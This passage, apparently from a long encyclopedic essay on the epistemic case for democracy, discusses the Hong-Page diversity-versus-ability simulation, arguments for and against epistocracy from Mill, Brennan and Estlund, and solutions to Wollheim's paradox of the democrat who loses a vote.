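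Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 possible solutions and 6,840 search procedures, in which a group of ten random procedures outperformed a group of the ten best. Thompson obtained the same result but disputed the explanation. Groups that Thompson chose to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to Landemore's argument.

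The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's result, and that the dispute is about what counts as diversity. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes a plausible mechanism. Members of a random group start in different directions and seldom all get stuck in the same place, whereas the best individual searchers tend to use similar methods. The random group's advantage depends on the problem having many tempting but inferior solutions and many possible ways to search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that ability tends to matter more than diversity in difficult technical and mathematical problems.

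The defenders make a good case that a different approach can be worth more than another expert of the same kind. But this does not establish Landemore's claim about numbers, because a group of P's needs only one Q, and adding more P's would not help. The model also assumes that everybody recognises a better solution once someone finds it, whereas people in politics often disagree about which solution is better even after a long discussion.

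### Rule by the knowledgeable

If some people judge political questions better than others, the third premise could support epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. In 1861 Mill proposed a mild form in which most adults would have one vote and the better educated would have several. He would have excluded people who couldn't read or do arithmetic, paid no tax or couldn't support themselves.

In *What justifies electoral voice?*, Turner identifies three arguments in Mill for giving educated citizens extra votes. The extra votes would stop a working-class majority from passing laws for its own benefit, show that society valued learning, and give more weight to opinions that were more likely to be right. The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in 2016 that citizens have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions that others make incompetently, much as defendants have a right to a competent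 jury. Brennan thinks this right could justify restricting or weighting the vote.

Mill nevertheless considered it a "personal injustice" to deny someone any vote because of ignorance. Turner asks why, since the votes of some very ignorant people might make government worse, and answers that voting has two purposes. It makes people's interests and circumstances known to legislators, which requires no expertise, and it helps determine policy, which does require expertise. The first purpose requires that everyone have a voice, while the second allows some people to have more votes than others.

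But giving some people extra votes can leave everyone else with little influence. If 20 people in a population of 100 have five votes each, they hold 100 votes to the others' 80 and can decide every issue by voting together. Mill ruled out extra votes on that scale. With three votes each, the 20 would still need only 11 of the other 80 to join them for a majority.

The demographic objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, is that any measure of political expertise is likely to favour people from similar backgrounds, who may share biases that harm everyone else. When literacy tests for voters ended in the American South, state money shifted towards counties with more Black residents. Officials had used those tests to exclude Black citizens, so the episode doesn't show how a test given in good faith would work. But even a test given in good faith would give politicians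 less reason to find out what the people who failed it needed.

Estlund's objection to rule by experts applies even if the experts know best. He says that people who infer a right to rule from knowledge of what should be done commit the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, if one religion is true, its followers know something important that others don't, but this doesn't entitle them to rule people who doubt it. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, which exclude views such as the belief that one race should rule another. People with qualified views will disagree about who the experts are, so rule by any group of experts fails this requirement.

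Under this theory, which Estlund calls epistemic proceduralism, democracy has to do better than chance and be the most accurate of the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept, even if other procedures would be more accurate. Estlund thinks fairness alone isn't enough, because a coin toss is just as fair as a vote and few people would accept one in place of an election. He concludes that people must expect votes to be at least somewhat intelligent. This doesn't quite follow, because the Rae-Taylor theorem gives another reason to prefer a vote. Majority rule gives people what they want more often than a coin toss does, even if no option is objectively correct.

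Landemore thinks Estlund concedes too much to the experts. She argues that if the whole group is the most reliable judge, no smaller group has a claim to rule. This would answer epistocracy more completely, but it depends on disputed claims about diversity, whereas Estlund's answer works even if experts are more accurate. Estlund, however, has to explain why a reasonable person may doubt that the experts are wise but may not doubt that majorities do better than chance.

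### Wollheim's paradox

The philosopher Richard Wollheim described a puzzle in 1962 about a democrat who loses a vote. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, presents it in four steps:

1. A voter believes that policy A ought to be enacted.
2. As a democrat, the voter also believes that whatever the majority chooses ought to be enacted.
3. The majority chooses B, which is incompatible with A.
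4. The voter must therefore believe that B ought to be enacted, which seems to contradict the first step.

One solution is for the voter to treat the result as evidence and change their mind about A. *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986), Estlund's doctoral dissertation, calls this the Correction Solution. It makes sense if votes are statements about the common interest, but Estlund already worried that it might amount to simple deference to the majority.

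Goodin points out in *The paradox of persisting opposition* how much deference trusting majorities could require. Suppose that 10,000 people vote independently between A and B, each with a 51% chance of choosing correctly, and B wins by 5,100 to 4,900. This result is about 3,000 times as likely if B is correct as if A is correct. Someone who was 99% sure of A before the vote should now be about 97% sure of B. By this reasoning, even a small majority should persuade almost everyone, and political opposition should disappear.

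The conclusion is much weaker if voters share their evidence. If that evidence is sound in 80% of decisions, as in the earlier example, a majority's choice is at most 4-to-1 evidence. Someone who was 99% sure of A for separate reasons should still be about 96% sure after a majority votes against it. *Rationalizing Persisting Opposition* adds that majorities carry weight on shared facts but not on evaluations. A person on the losing side of a tax vote might therefore accept the majority's view of how much the tax will raise and still think the tax is unjust.

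González-Ricoy prefers a solution in which the loser accepts the result without changing their mind. The voter believes that policy A is just, and also that the government may legitimately carry out policy B because it won a fair vote. These two beliefs come from different principles. Estlund makes a similar point about juries. A jailer may think that a prisoner is innocent and still have a duty not to open the cell, provided that the trial was fair and trials are reasonably reliable.

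González-Ricoy gives three reasons to respect a fair vote even when its result is unjust. People can reasonably disagree about justice, it is paternalistic to overrule them for their own good, and a community has a right to make its own mistakes. These reasons apply only if the decision mainly affects members of the community, everyone's vote counts equally, and the losers are free to protest.

González-Ricoy also argues against adopting the majority's view, because if everyone voted for whatever they expected the majority to choose, there would be no majority opinion to follow. Similarly, a group of friends can't order dinner if each of them wants only what the others want. This is a strong objection to following the majority before a vote, but it doesn't apply to people who vote for what they believe and reconsider afterwards.

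The two solutions differ in what the people harmed by a decision must accept. Under the first solution, the forty-nine losers in the example with stakes of 1 and 10 would have to believe that their loss is probably for the best. But the fifty-one voted for their own interests, so the result is no evidence of what is best for everyone, and the forty-nine know better than anyone how much they are losing.

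The second solution lets them go on believing that B is better and try to win the next vote, which requires persuading only two people. In the meantime they bear the whole loss, and in return they know only that the procedure treated them as equals. That may be enough if they usually win other votes, but it is much less persuasive for a persistent minority. González-Ricoy's reasons are also weaker when a decision mainly harms the losers. Overruling a majority to protect other people from it isn't paternalistic, and a community's right to make its own mistakes is harder to defend when the mistakes of one part of the community harm another part.
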